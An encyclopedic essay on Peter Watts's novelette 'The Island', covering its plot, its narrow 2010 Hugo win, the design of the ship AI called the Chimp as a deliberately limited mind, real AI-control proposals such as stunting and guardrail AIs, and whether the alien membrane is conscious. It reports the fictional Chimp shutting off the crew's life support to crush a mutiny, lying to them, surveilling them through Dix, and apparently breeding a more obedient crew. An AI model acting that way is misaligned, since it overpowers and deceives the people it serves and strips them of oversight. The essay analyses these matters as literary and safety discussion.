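# Peter Watts's "The Island": a ship AI kept limited on purpose and an alien that may not be conscious

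## The story and its setting

"The Island" is a science fiction novelette by the Canadian writer Peter Watts, published in 2009. It is set aboard the *Eriophora*, a hollowed asteroid with a small black hole at its core, which has spent billions of years crossing the galaxy and building wormhole gates for later travellers. An AI that the crew call the Chimp runs the ship. Its makers deliberately limited its intelligence, and it wakes a few sleeping humans when a build may need judgement it doesn't have. During the build in this story, the ship finds a living membrane wrapped around a red dwarf star, and something in the membrane appears to be signalling to the ship. The story won the 2010 Hugo Award for Best Novelette, and Watts has since written a series about the same ship, the Sunflowers cycle.

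### Publication and the Hugo

Watts, born in Calgary in 1958, earned a doctorate in zoology and worked as a marine-mammal biologist before he became known as a novelist. His best-known book is *Blindsight* (2006), which SF Encyclopedia's *Watts, Peter* calls perhaps his most impressive single work. In it, a human expedition meets aliens who respond extremely quickly and efficiently because they have no consciousness. *Blindsight* helps explain much of how Watts treats the alien in "The Island".

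The story came out in July 2009 in *The New Space Opera 2*. Gardner Dozois and Jonathan Strahan edited the anthology for the HarperCollins imprint Eos, according to Telltale Books' *The Island*. Strahan and Rich Horton then each included the story in their best-of-the-year volumes, according to Worlds Without End's *The Island*. Locus' *2010 Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award Finalists* (2010) also lists it as a finalist for that award, a juried prize for short science fiction.

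The Hugo is a vote by members of the World Science Fiction Convention, held in 2010 under the name Aussiecon 4, and this one was close. "The Island" had five rivals:

- "Overtime" by Charles Stross
- "Eros, Philia, Agape" by Rachel Swirsky
- "It Takes Two" by Nicola Griffith
- "One of Our Bastards is Missing" by Paul Cornell
- "Sinner, Baker, Fabulist, Priest; Red Mask, Black Mask, Gentleman, Beast" by Eugie Foster

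Hugo voters rank the finalists. In each round of counting, the story with the fewest votes is eliminated and its ballots go to the voters' next choices. Aussiecon 4's *2010 Hugo Awards Voting and Nominations* (2010) shows that Stross led Watts 179 to 154 on first preferences. Watts led by two votes in the fourth round and trailed by twelve in the fifth. He won the last round 331 to 328, after the ballots for Swirsky's story were redistributed.

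"The Island" won the Hugo by three votes, so sympathy for Watts could have decided the result, though the ballots can't show whether it did. In December 2009, US border guards stopped Watts as he was leaving for Canada, and one of them punched him. A jury later convicted him of obstructing an officer. Abigail Nussbaum (2010), in *The 2010 Hugo Awards*, predicted before the vote that either Stross or Watts would win, and thought sympathy over the border case would help Watts. The author biography in Tachyon Publications' *Fold Catastrophes* jokingly makes the same suggestion.

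### The mission and the people on it

Some reviews get details of the story wrong. Nussbaum says that the ship left Earth hundreds of years ago and that the AI insists the alien is space junk. Another review, *2010 Hugo nominee, novelette* (2010), suggests that the crew are immortal. The full text, reprinted in the European Astrobiology Institute's anthology *Strangest of All*, contradicts all three claims.

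A build starts long before the ship arrives. Self-replicating robots (the crew call them "vons", after the mathematician John von Neumann) fly ahead to the site, feed on dust and asteroids, and multiply into refineries and factories that assemble a giant ring. The *Eriophora* then flies through the ring at about sixty thousand kilometres a second, a fifth of the speed of light, and the black hole inside the ship opens the wormhole as it passes. This releases a burst of gamma rays and X-rays that kills any living thing nearby. The ship never slows down, because the burst would catch it. It can barely turn, because changing its heading by a tenth of a degree would cause serious damage, and at half a degree the black hole would continue straight ahead through the rest of the ship.

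The people building the gates don't know who benefits from them. Sunday Ahzmundin, the crew member who narrates, has watched many gates open. Some stayed dark until the ship lost sight of them. Others let out things she compares to gods and demons, and occasionally vessels that looked a little like human ones. The crew used to hail them but eventually gave up because nobody ever answered. Earth is gone, burned by the Sun about a billion years after the ship left. No one aboard knows whether the humans who sent the *Eriophora* have any descendants that deserve the name.

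The crew last this long by sleeping through nearly all of it. Each of them has two or three hundred years of waking life, broken into short stretches thousands of years or more apart, and they learn to use it sparingly. "How long?" is the first question everyone asks on waking, though by the time the story opens, Sunday no longer wants to know the answer. The crew also have a rule against looking one another up in the log, so that when a friend hasn't shared a shift for several builds, they can go on hoping the friend is asleep and not dead.

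The crew also live with an enemy, the Chimp. Long ago they mutinied, and the Chimp beat them by shutting off their life support. Since then the two sides have kept a resentful truce, because neither can do the job alone. The crew have burned out the Chimp's cameras in some parts of the ship, along with the links that once connected their brains to it. They discuss anything important face to face and leave one another no written messages between builds, because the Chimp has thousands of years to search for them.

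When Sunday wakes, the first person she sees is Dix, a young man with a slightly lopsided face who tells her he is her son. She has never met him. The Chimp made him from her genes and those of her former lover Kai. Sunday eventually works out that the Chimp also raised him, since the crew records have no trace of him before his mid-teens. He was born more than ten thousand years ago but has lived only about twenty of those years. Dix can do enormous sums in his head but is very bad at drawing conclusions that nobody has spelled out for him. His link to the Chimp still works, and he believes in the mission. He calls the Chimp "he", while the rest of the crew say "it".

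### What happens

The Chimp has woken Sunday out of turn because the star ahead, a red dwarf called DHF428, is flickering in a regular pattern. The ship is half a light year away. She bullies the Chimp into turning some of the construction robots into a makeshift telescope, and goes back to sleep for ten months. When she wakes, the robots' images show the star burning steadily, so whatever is flickering must lie between the robots and the ship. It is a film of living tissue, about a millimetre thick, that encloses the whole star. The film makes the light blink by darkening and clearing. The Chimp thinks the blinking may be only a biological rhythm. Sunday notices that each cycle of pulses gradually slows, and takes the slowing as a request to stop.

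They flash a reply with the ship's lasers. Sunday sets her alarm to wake her alone, well before any answer could come, and calculates that the signalling part of the membrane is nearly six thousand kilometres across. Dix has let himself into her rooms uninvited, and she describes it to him as an island. He points out how unlikely it is that the ship would happen to be heading for the only such patch on so vast a surface. She makes him draw the conclusion that there must be many Islands. Then she realises that the Chimp is telling him what to say. She throws him out and tells him he can come back once he has destroyed his link.

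By the next waking the signal has changed. Patterns on the membrane now show a spot moving sideways from the place where the ship is due to pass through, towards a point six light seconds to starboard. Even Dix understands that the Island wants the gate somewhere else. The ship would do the Island little harm by punching a hole in the film, but the gate would burn it when it opened. There are 182 days left. The Chimp refuses to move the site, because that would raise the risk of missing the gate and nothing in its instructions counts the Island as a reason to accept that risk. Sunday looks for evidence that the Island is dangerous, which might have persuaded the Chimp, and finds none. She ends up convinced that it is harmless, and better than anything human.

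She and Dix quarrel badly about it. Hoping for an ally, she breaks the rule about checking and looks for his other parent, Kai. She learns that Kai died three builds ago, together with her friend Connie, after an airlock jammed and they had to crawl along the outside of the hull. Dix was awake at the time. She hits him in the face. He tells her he has burned out his link, as she asked, and admits that the Chimp suggested it. They talk, and the story strongly implies that they then have sex. Soon afterwards she finds him asleep with a cable running into his head, connecting him to the Chimp again.

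From this she concludes that the Chimp is breeding a more obedient crew to replace the old one. She also suspects that it was involved in the deaths of Kai and Connie, though Watts never confirms this. So when Dix goes out onto the hull for a drill, she threatens to leave him there to die of radiation unless the Chimp moves the gate. It agrees in exchange for a future favour, which it hasn't asked for by the end of the story.

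The gate moves to the place the Island indicated. In the last two minutes before the ship reaches it, a second signal comes from straight ahead. It is a frantic plea to stop from another creature that nobody knew was there, and the opening gate kills that creature. Sunday decides that the Island used the ship as a weapon, though she never learns whether the motive was war, territory or a family quarrel.

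### The other Sunflowers stories

Watts wrote "The Island" first, and nearly everything he has added to the cycle since is set earlier. Sources give two dates for "Giants" because it appeared in the anthology *Extreme Planets* in 2013 and again in *Clarkesworld* magazine in September 2014, as Author Wars' *Giants* shows. The table follows one common ordering of the events.

| Work, in order of events | First appeared | Form |
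|---|---|---|
| "Hotshot" | 2014 | novelette |
| *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* | 2018 | novella |
| "Giants" | 2013 | novelette |
| "Hitchhiker" | 2018 | fragment, online |
| "Strategic Retreat" | 2021 | fragment, online |
| "Remora" | 2022 | fragment, online |
| "Outtake" | 2025 | fragment, online |
| "The Island" | 2009 | novelette |

The position of "Giants" is debatable. The reading order in File 770 (2018) puts it last, after "The Island". Nobody seems to doubt that *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* comes before "The Island". It is the longest piece, at 41,300 words, and is about the crew's revolt, which Sunday mentions only in passing in "The Island".

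Watts is still adding to the series, and put another fragment, "Periscope Depth", online in 2026. The collection *Fold Catastrophes*, which Tachyon Publications released in September 2026, includes a story with the plot of "Giants": a gate-building ship survives a passage through a red giant star by hiding inside an ice giant planet. A longer work, *Gremlin*, is due in 2027. Tachyon describes it as a thriller about the things that come out of the gates and hunt the *Eriophora*, with an AI that has to decide "who—or what—is human".

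### What reviewers made of it

Most reviewers liked the story a great deal. Robert E. Waters, in his review *The New Space Opera 2*, called it "truly splendid" and a model of what the anthology's editors meant by new space opera, and he found nothing really wrong with it. The reviewer for Reactor preferred it to all the other short fiction on that year's Hugo ballot. *The Island by Peter Watts* (2010), a short blog review, called it "rigorous and bleak". When the story reappeared in Watts's collection *Beyond the Rift*, the Publishers Weekly review described it as a vision of "blindly expansionist colonialism". That description fits a ship that can't stop building roads for an empire that may no longer exist, but it fits the ending less well because the local inhabitant turns out to be quite capable of exploiting the colonists.

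Nussbaum's review is the most useful, because she is neither a fan nor hostile. She found the premise familiar: a road crew finds that it is about to pave over a rare form of life. She also thought the spaceship and the hard science almost quaint next to the rest of the shortlist. Sunday's voice, bored and distant from other people, won her over, as did the way discovering the alien turns a labourer into an explorer. She read the ending as typical Watts, with humans, AIs and aliens all equally rotten, but found the story too exciting to be depressing.

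The main complaint came from *2010 Hugo nominee, novelette*, which gave the story a B-minus. Its reviewer thought it well written and was moved by it, but found the world "needlessly complex" and suspected Watts of showing off. The reviewer felt that the real story is about Sunday and Dix, and that it could have reached the same emotional point in a plainer setting. The complaint is partly fair, because the text is full of invented terms and half-explained physics, and a first-time reader can easily lose track of why the ship can't just go round. But Dix would be hard to move to a plainer setting. He is strange because a limited machine, the Chimp, brought him up alone, and Sunday distrusts him because of her feud with the Chimp, which is older than most species. Without the Chimp and the long sleeps, the story would be about a mother meeting a grown son she never knew.

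## Why the ship's AI was built with limited intelligence

Dix has looked up the Chimp's name, learned that a chimpanzee was an animal that couldn't talk, and taken offence on the AI's behalf. Sunday tells him the crew chose the name because the AI has roughly as many synapses (connections between nerve cells, or the machine equivalent) as a chimpanzee had. Dix isn't satisfied, and asks why anyone would give it a small brain and then complain that it's stupid. Moments later Sunday realises that the Chimp is telling him what to say through the link in his head. Watts doesn't say how much of the question was Dix's own, so the Chimp may have been asking about itself.

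### What the Chimp can and can't do

In "The Island", the Chimp steers the ship between stars, directs the construction robots and calculates million-digit primes almost instantly. It identifies the pigments in the living membrane from their light and suggests what kind of cell might contain them. It can improvise a little if the crew stray from the mission. But it can't see that a signal that keeps slowing down might mean "stop".

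The Chimp is also bad at noticing what it needs to find out. When Sunday wants to borrow the robots for a telescope, it objects that this would take resources away from the build. She tells it to factor in the risk posed by something powerful enough to dim a star, and it says it doesn't have enough information to do so. She points out that it has no information at all and should get some, and it reassigns the robots at once. The designers meant for a human to add one step of reasoning like this and for the machine to do the rest.

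The Chimp normally decides when a build needs people, although the crew can set their own alarms. Dix tells Sunday that he didn't want her awake and could have managed the whole build himself. She comes to think that the flickering star was not the Chimp's only reason for waking her. She believes it had finally understood that Dix, her son, whom it had raised alone, was defective, and that it hoped she could fix him.

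The link lets the Chimp put data directly into a person's brain, and Dix doesn't understand why the others waste time talking when they could get briefings that way. He also learns and trains through the link. The Chimp uses him to see into the crew's private rooms, and Sunday calls him a human periscope.

When Sunday finds Dix connected by cable again, she checks the data rate, which is too low for even a sharp picture. Yet his eyes and fingers twitch as if he were living in a complete world. She concludes that the Chimp has taught him to accept a much simpler world than other people live in, because simple people are easier to manage.

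### The designers' argument

Sunday explains the design to Dix twice. The first time, she says nobody can predict a system more complex than themselves, so people who want a project to stay on course after they are gone shouldn't hand it to something "guaranteed to develop its own agenda". The second time, she is more forgiving and says the designers "didn't know how else to keep the mission stable across deep time". They also knew circumstances would change, she says, and they sent humans to deal with whatever the Chimp couldn't.

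Put together, the argument has five premises. Sunday doesn't state all of them, and the notes in brackets mark what a reader has to reconstruct:

1. The designers will die long before the mission ends, and nobody will be able to correct the machine afterwards. (Sunday says only that they would be gone.)
2. The designers can't predict a mind more complex than their own, and such a mind will develop its own aims.
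3. A simple enough mind will keep the aims it started with. (Sunday says they built something that couldn't go off track, but not that its simplicity is enough to guarantee this.)
4. Humans can supply the judgement that the simple mind lacks.
5. The humans will stay loyal to the mission, or the machine will be able to stop them if they don't. (This one is entirely a reconstruction, but the design fails without it.)

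The designers feared goal drift, a gradual change in an agent's goals away from what its makers intended. They therefore limited the AI's abilities to make it safer, an approach called capability limitation.

### How well the argument holds up

Earth was too far away to correct the Chimp, but the crew once had clearance to reprogram the criteria it works by. They lost that clearance around the time they discovered that the planners had foreseen a mutiny. The planners had provided a way to correct the machine, then arranged for the crew to lose it just when they most wanted to use it. This makes sense from the planners' side, since they would not want a crew in revolt to rewrite the mission. But it means that the Chimp's rules are beyond correction because the planners chose to make them so.

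Sunday's claim about complex minds is weaker than she makes it sound. She attributes it to Ashby's Law, which the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) as the law of requisite variety. The law is about control, but Sunday is talking about prediction. Suppose a system can face D different disturbances, its controller has R possible responses, and any single response produces a different outcome for each disturbance. Then the controller can't reduce the number of possible outcomes below D/R. With twelve disturbances and three responses, at least four outcomes remain possible. To guarantee a single outcome, the controller would need twelve responses.

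A complex mind will not necessarily change its aims. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a capable agent has a reason to protect its goal, because a future version of itself with different goals would do less to achieve the present one. If Omohundro is right, the main danger from a cleverer Chimp would have been that it would defend a badly specified goal very effectively.

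The planners could defend their decision to limit the AI by pointing to their own crew. Letson (2018), in *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, explains that in the novella *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* the mission's planners bred the crew for the job, educated and conditioned them for it, and adjusted their brains. Sunday, a crew member, once believed in the mission wholeheartedly, but the crew still rebelled. Within the story, this is decent evidence that complex minds drift from their intended goals despite great efforts to prevent it. It is weaker evidence about a machine, which might have a more clearly defined goal than any human does.

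The Chimp, by contrast, has kept its aim. Sunday says that its rules are ten billion years old. But it has changed how it pursues that aim, and here Ashby's law is more useful than Sunday's version of it. The Chimp can't give itself a larger range of responses, because its makers fixed its intelligence. To keep control of people more complex than it is, it has to make them less varied. It does this temporarily by keeping nearly all of them asleep, and could do it permanently by raising people like Dix.

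The designers put humans aboard because humans are varied and unpredictable, but Dix, whom the Chimp raised, can't make the intuitive leaps that justify carrying a crew. Sunday compares the Chimp to a wolf in an old myth that raises a human child. The wolf can teach the child about packs and how to get around on all fours, but not how to walk upright or talk. If she is right about its plan for a new crew, the Chimp is making its job easier by getting rid of the human judgement it was supposed to rely on.

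Borrowing human judgement is also difficult for the Chimp. It has to recognise when it needs help, which takes some of the judgement it lacks. It does this well with the flickering star, which it flags as possible contact even though it suspects a biological rhythm. A human then has to put the advice in terms the Chimp can use. Sunday gets her telescope by presenting the unknown signal as a risk to construction, which the Chimp already takes into account. She can't persuade it to move the gate for the Island's sake, because its criteria give no weight to the Island's life.

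### A small mind with a great deal of power

The designers limited the Chimp's intelligence but gave it control of nearly everything on the ship. It runs life support and the crew's sleep schedule, and it controls much of what the crew can find out about the ship.

The Chimp also has far more time than the crew. By the start of the novella, the ship has been travelling for about 66 million years. A crew member who had spent 250 of those years awake would have been awake for one year in every 264,000, while the Chimp would have been running the whole time. Sunday has no proof that it searches the ship by brute force while the crew sleeps, but her worry is reasonable, because a million years of searching can turn up things that a faster mind would miss in an afternoon.

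Low intelligence leaves the Chimp open to bluffing. When Sunday threatens to let Dix die, the Chimp tells her that she loves him, apparently because it has read that mothers love their sons. She denies it but feels a cold lump in her chest, which suggests that the Chimp's crude guess may not be far wrong. But it can't tell whether she means the threat, and she knows that a simpler system is at a disadvantage when it tries to understand a more complex one. This makes it easier for the crew to influence the Chimp, whether or not they are right.

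With Earth gone and the gates' users silent, a person in the Chimp's position would eventually wonder, as many of the crew have, whether the mission still has a point and whether to stop. The Chimp can't, because the fixed goal that keeps it from drifting also keeps it from asking what the goal was for.

The planners can reasonably reply that a machine able to decide its mission is pointless could also decide so wrongly, especially with the poor evidence available on this ship. A gate that stays dark until the ship loses sight of it might carry traffic for the next billion years. The travellers' silence proves little either, since they could be using the gates without wanting to talk to the builders. An AI free to weigh evidence like this might have given up after a dozen gates, ending a project meant for people not yet born because nobody had contacted the ship. By the planners' own standard,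 the Chimp is a success because it is still building gates.

This is a strong defence of a fixed goal, but it doesn't justify giving the Chimp power over the crew's air with no means of appeal. The planners could have let the crew change the criteria through a slow procedure, such as requiring agreement between shifts many builds apart, so that no single bored or angry group could do it. Even that procedure would be hard to protect while the Chimp decides who wakes up.

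### What *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* adds

The novella describes the Chimp more fully than "The Island" does, and differently in places. Di Filippo (2018), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, says the designers limited it so that it wouldn't meddle creatively with the mission and so that the endless monotony wouldn't drive it mad. Sunday never mentions the second reason in "The Island", but it strengthens the designers' case, since boredom helps turn the human crew against the mission. Di Filippo also rates the Chimp's intelligence slightly below an average human's, which is higher than its name suggests. The Chimp can make fresh copies of itself, because everything wears out eventually.

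The two works also differ on how the Chimp came to be limited. In "The Island", Dix suggests that its makers lobotomised it, but Sunday tells him they built it stupid from the start. In the novella, she remembers that it seemed to play for a time during its development. Then it reached some limit and became, in a line that Letson quotes, "a happy stunted being who didn't know or care" what it had lost. Letson thinks Sunday is projecting her own frustrations onto the machine, which is plausible because her makers designed her for a purpose too. If her memory is accurate, though, the designers stopped a mind that was growing on its own, and they must have had some idea of what they were stopping.

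At first Sunday is closer to the Chimp than anyone else aboard. Elitist Book Reviews' *Freeze Frame Revolution* quotes the phrase "Chimp's lapdog" to describe her at this stage. Then she goes looking for a missing crewmate. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, describes how she uncovers the secrets behind the death of her friend Lian and the disappearances of other crew members. In Tzer Island's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (2018), the turning point is a hidden chamber that shows her how the ship has been dealing with its people. JJ, who reviewed the novella for File 770, says the AI has been lying to them.

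Reviewers mostly avoid spoiling exactly what the Chimp has done, but they agree that its conduct comes from its mission. TeleRead (2018) refers to the "ruthless limits" of its mission parameters. According to the review in Amazing Stories, it is devoted to the mission and cares about the crew only because the mission requires them. Such a goal does not reward honesty. The Chimp also doesn't need to be brilliant to deceive people who are unconscious almost all the time and depend on it for news of what happened while they slept. Whether limited intelligence keeps an AI from fooling people depends on the circumstances, as the novella illustrates well.

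Sunday joins a very long conspiracy. She finds it harder to identify the enemy, because the Chimp only carries out a plan made by people who have been dead for millions of years. Tzer Island regards those planners as the real opponents, and Sunday says much the same in "The Island", where she complains that they are still in control. Di Filippo calls the ending "satisfyingly non-conclusive" and says it overturns many earlier assumptions. Whatever the rebels achieve doesn't last, and the Chimp still runs the ship in "The Island".

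Watts gives a smaller and funnier demonstration of the Chimp's limits in "Remora", the fragment he posted in July 2022. Three frightened people have boarded a shuttle to escape from *Araneus*, another asteroid with a black hole inside. They ask the Chimp to bring them home. It says that it will once everyone is aboard, and that one person is still missing. They call the roll and all three answer, but the Chimp keeps waiting. Then something thumps against the outside of the shuttle, the clamps release, and the Chimp cheerfully announces that they are on their way.

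The Chimp has apparently counted the thing on the hull as a person. It refuses to leave anyone behind, a kind rule that most passengers would want a rescue system to follow. But the rule depends on what counts as a person, and the Chimp won't accept correction from the three people best placed to know. Watts doesn't explain the error, so the cause could be a faulty sensor or something more sinister.

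### Comparison with real proposals

AI safety researchers don't seem to have produced a well-known discussion of the Chimp, but some have proposed similar designs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea "stunting", which means restricting an AI's mental abilities or the information it can reach. He wrote that an AI with too few restrictions may still be dangerous, while one with too many may be no more useful than ordinary software. He considered stunting and other controls, such as confining an AI or setting tripwires that shut it down if it misbehaves, to be temporary measures at best.

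The Chimp's makers stunted its intellect and relied on that as a permanent safeguard, without confining it. If anything, the crew are confined, and the only tripwire Sunday describes is the one they set off by rebelling.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre is most worried about AI systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and he would prevent developers from building them. The Chimp is highly autonomous. It is also fairly general, since it flies a ship, manages factories and raises a child, though badly. Only its intelligence is low, so it would probably fall outside the combination that Aguirre most wants to stop. He would still regulate systems that have only some of these properties, but the Chimp suggests that regulators would also need to consider what a system controls, because the Chimp would be far less of a threat to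 the crew if it couldn't turn off their air.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no agency. It would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own in the world. This is nearly the opposite of the Chimp, which has a mission but limited intelligence. Aboard the *Eriophora*, a Scientist AI could have estimated the chance that the flickering was a message, and it would have had no mission to defend against the crew. However, it couldn't have replaced the Chimp, because nobody would be awake to act on its answers for thousands of years at a time.

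Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. That would suit the *Eriophora* better, since the Chimp could keep flying and building while a more intelligent system with no goals of its own checked its plans. The planners would still have had to decide before launch what counted as harm. The criteria they gave the Chimp for protecting alien life covered planets and spacefaring technology, but not a living membrane around a star.

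## Whether the Island thinks, and whether it is conscious

The membrane around DHF428 forms a sphere about 350 light seconds from the star, or seven tenths of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The Chimp estimates that it is no more than two millimetres thick, because a thicker film would have detectably affected the robots that flew through it. Sunday assumes one millimetre in her calculations.

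### What it is made of

Two of the film's pigments exist on Earth: phaeophytin, a relative of chlorophyll, and eumelanin, which darkens human hair. Sunday concludes that the film lives on starlight. It also seems to feed on organic molecules from the surrounding dust cloud, which it concentrates inside the bubble.

The Chimp suggests that the film is made of chromatophores, cells that hold tiny grains of pigment. A cell is clear when its grains clump together and dark when they spread out. Some fish and frogs change colour this way. The Island signals by sending waves of darkness across the film, so that from the ship a shadow seems to slide over the star. The waves travel at 59,000 kilometres a second, about half a million times faster than the quickest human nerve impulses. Sunday guesses that some kind of organic superconductor explains the speed.

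Watts's figures don't all agree. Dix and the Chimp give the film's mass as 1.4 yottagrams, and the Chimp adds that this is half the mass of Mercury. A film of this size with the density of water would have a mass of about 140 yottagrams, which is nearly half of Mercury's. Dix also gives an area for the film that is fifty times too large. Sunday's claim that the star's wind keeps the bubble taut is doubtful too, because gravity would pull on each square metre of film hundreds of thousands of times harder than a wind like the Sun's could push.

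Sunday calls the creature "a live Dyson sphere". Julie Nováková, the evolutionary biologist who edited *Strangest of All*, explains the term in a commentary printed after the story. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed that a civilisation might surround its star to use all of its power, an idea Olaf Stapledon had put in a novel in 1937. The structure could be a solid shell or, more plausibly, a swarm of separate objects. Either would give off waste heat, so astronomers search for stars that are too bright in infrared and too dim in visible light. They have found a few odd candidates but confirmed none as Dyson spheres, and dust or an unseen companion star could explain them.

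The film is shaped like a Dyson sphere, but it is mostly transparent and lets much of the starlight escape. Its tissue is continuous, so it isn't a Dyson swarm either. "Membrane" is the best word for the whole, and "the Island" properly refers to one thinking patch of it.

### How fast it could think

Light takes about 8.3 minutes to cross one astronomical unit, the distance from the Earth to the Sun. To get halfway round a shell of that radius, a signal has to travel π times as far, which takes about 26 minutes even at the speed of light. The film around DHF428 is smaller, so light would need only about 18 minutes. But the film's own signals travel at a fifth of the speed of light:

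- Distance halfway round: π × 105 million km ≈ 330 million km
- Time: 330 million km ÷ 59,000 km/s ≈ 5,600 seconds, or about 93 minutes

A question sent from one side of the film to the other would take more than three hours to get an answer. If a tenth of a second is long enough for signals to cross a human brain and produce a joined-up thought, a mind spread over the whole film would run about 56,000 times slower than a human one. A thought that takes a person one second would take it more than fifteen hours.

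Sunday doesn't believe that such a mind could exist. She says a self holds together only if its parts can reach one another within a tenth of a second. Her evidence is that when surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a person's brain, the halves can develop separate tastes and aims. A signal in the film travels about 5,900 kilometres in a tenth of a second, so she infers that the Island is that wide. She hasn't measured it, and no instrument on the ship has found an edge.

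The estimate of its brainpower is just as rough. Sunday imagines a disc of that width packed with human brain tissue and gets the equivalent of two quadrillion human brains. The real cells must be sparse enough to see through, so she divides by a hundred thousand, which is only a guess, and gets twenty billion. Redoing the sum with 1.3 litres per brain gives about two hundred million, which is still a lot.

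Her time limit is also open to question. She says it applies to any circuit that processes information, but the evidence she gives comes from human patients. A slower system might stay unified across longer delays if everything else in it were slow too. Signals could cross the whole film and back about 1,400 times in the 182 days that remain when Sunday asks the Chimp to move the gate.

The ending, though, suggests that the Island and the creature the gate kills have separate minds. The Island doesn't warn the creature, although a signal through the film could have reached it in half a minute.

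### The evidence for intelligence

The first message is weak evidence, because the Chimp could be right that the slowing pulses are only a biological rhythm. The second is much harder to explain that way. The Island drops the first signal as soon as the ship's laser reaches it, and starts a new display at the exact point where the ship is due to pass through the film four months later.

To produce that display, the Island had to track a distant ship, project its course and draw the result so that a stranger with different eyes could read it. It also connected the ship with the half-built machinery on the other side of the film. Dix suggests that it may have seen a gate before, while Sunday thinks it worked out the danger from the loose parts. Dix's explanation requires memory and Sunday's requires inference, so the Island is intelligent in either case.

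### The evidence for experience

Sunday observes much clearer evidence that the Island thinks than that it is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be the Island. Much of what she believes about it goes beyond what she observes.

| What Sunday observes | What she believes | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulses that keep slowing down | The Island is pleading for its life | A system that avoids damage without feeling anything |
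| Very fast signals in a large network | It has a self | Fast processing with no self |
| No weapons, predators or rivals | It is peaceful and better than humans | She has studied it briefly, from far away |
| A disordered last signal from the second creature | That creature is panicking | It had only moments to compose a message |

Her one real argument is that if a thinking network is big enough, "there's an I in the middle of it". The split-brain patients give some support to her claim that delay can break up a self, but they don't show that making a network larger creates one. It is also unclear whether her "I" has to feel anything or could just be whatever coordinates the network's behaviour.

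After the second creature dies, Sunday calls herself a fool for having believed in "sentience without sin". She no longer thinks the Island is innocent, but she still seems to think it is sentient.

She applies the same argument to the Chimp, saying it has an "I" just as she and Dix do. Yet she insists on calling it "it", because naming something is the first step towards humanising it. A machine could behave as the Chimp does without feeling anything. It speaks in a calm, friendly voice that reminds her of a psychopath, and when she threatens Dix, it goes quiet and she imagines it hunting for a loophole.

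Dix comes closest to defending the Chimp when he says that people are machines too, built from different materials. Sunday has no good answer, since by her own theory the Chimp is as much a someone as the Island. She reveres the Island and despises the Chimp for reasons that have little to do with which of them is conscious.

### What readers bring from *Blindsight*

The suspicion that the Island may feel nothing comes mainly from the unconscious aliens in Watts's earlier novel *Blindsight*. In the novel's notes, Watts gives his reasons for thinking such creatures are possible.

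Watts argues that consciousness does very little in routine conditions. The rest of the brain does most of the processing, and the conscious mind approves the results and treats them as its own. He also argues that a creature can track what others intend without being aware of itself. If this is right, something could predict people, bargain with them and deceive them without having any experiences.

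Consciousness also has disadvantages. Watts says it is slow and uses a lot of energy, and that attending to one's own sensations distracts from threats and opportunities. He mentions an experiment in which clever fruit flies lost out to stupid ones when competing for food, but he admits that this shows a disadvantage of intelligence rather than consciousness. He also cites a 2006 finding that people make better complex decisions when they don't consciously deliberate. But a large replication by Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues, reported in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015), found no such advantage.

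One objection is that natural selection would have eliminated consciousness if it were useless. Watts replies that dodos could have made the same argument for their own fitness shortly before they died out. Selection takes time and luck plays a part, so a trait's survival until now doesn't prove it is worth having. Even so, he says the objectors are probably right and that he hopes they are. He calls the novel a thought experiment and "nothing more".

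A more serious problem is that his human evidence comes from conscious people. They can do many things without paying attention, but they can also start paying attention when something goes wrong. It doesn't follow that a creature with no consciousness could do everything they do.

Nováková finds the Island's evolution so hard to imagine that she thinks some civilisation probably engineered it. If she is right, the argument about selection may not apply to the Island, because engineers could have included consciousness or left it out for reasons of their own.

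Very little of *Blindsight*'s argument is in "The Island". No character proposes that the Island is unconscious, and Sunday's theory suggests that it is conscious. The doubt comes from readers who know the novel, and chatbots may now be making it easier to take seriously. Classics of Science Fiction's *BLINDSIGHT by Peter Watts* (2026) finds the novel's premise much more acceptable than it was in 2006, because billions of people talk to intelligent programs that, the reviewer hopes, have no self-awareness.

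Bruce Sterling's "Swarm" (1982) had gone further by treating intelligence itself as dispensable. A human agent enters the nest of an insect-like species to exploit it. In response, the nest grows an intelligent member, which tells him that the species produces intelligence only as a tool for emergencies, because intelligent races don't last. The Island, by contrast, seems to be intelligent all the time. The plots are more alike than the ideas, since in both a human who expects to manage an encounter with an alien ends up serving its purposes.

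### Watts on conscious machines

Watts still treats intelligence and consciousness as different things, but he has had second thoughts about whether a conscious machine would want to live. His early novels contain "smart gels", cultured brain cells that are very clever and don't care whether they survive. In his blog post *The Aspirational Zombie* (2022), he says a book by the neuroscientist Mark Solms has made him reconsider. Solms argues that consciousness exists to deliver feelings, that feelings measure needs, and that only something driven to keep itself going has needs. If Solms is right, a machine without a survival drive would never become conscious.

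Watts isn't fully persuaded. He asks why the brain has to feel the result of its calculations when it could simply compare two numbers. He also points to split-brain patients, who seem to have two consciousnesses even though the brain stem, where Solms locates consciousness, remains undivided.

On Solms's theory, the Island looks like a better candidate for consciousness than the Chimp, because it apparently wants to live and the Chimp mainly wants to finish gates. But Paul Prescod, a commenter on the post, pointed out that anything with a goal has a reason to keep existing. So the Island could be trying to save itself in order to achieve a goal, without feeling anything.

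The same post discusses the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who describes the brain as a machine for predicting what will happen next. In Watts's account of the theory, consciousness arises when those predictions fail. A driver on a familiar road barely notices the journey until a child runs out in front of the car. Watts quotes a line from one of his own stories, "All gods are omniscient. All gods are zombies," to suggest that a mind that predicted everything correctly would have no use for awareness.

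This fits the Island well, since it saw the ship coming from half a light year away. On this theory, the creature the gate killed is the most likely to have been conscious, because it was taken by surprise.

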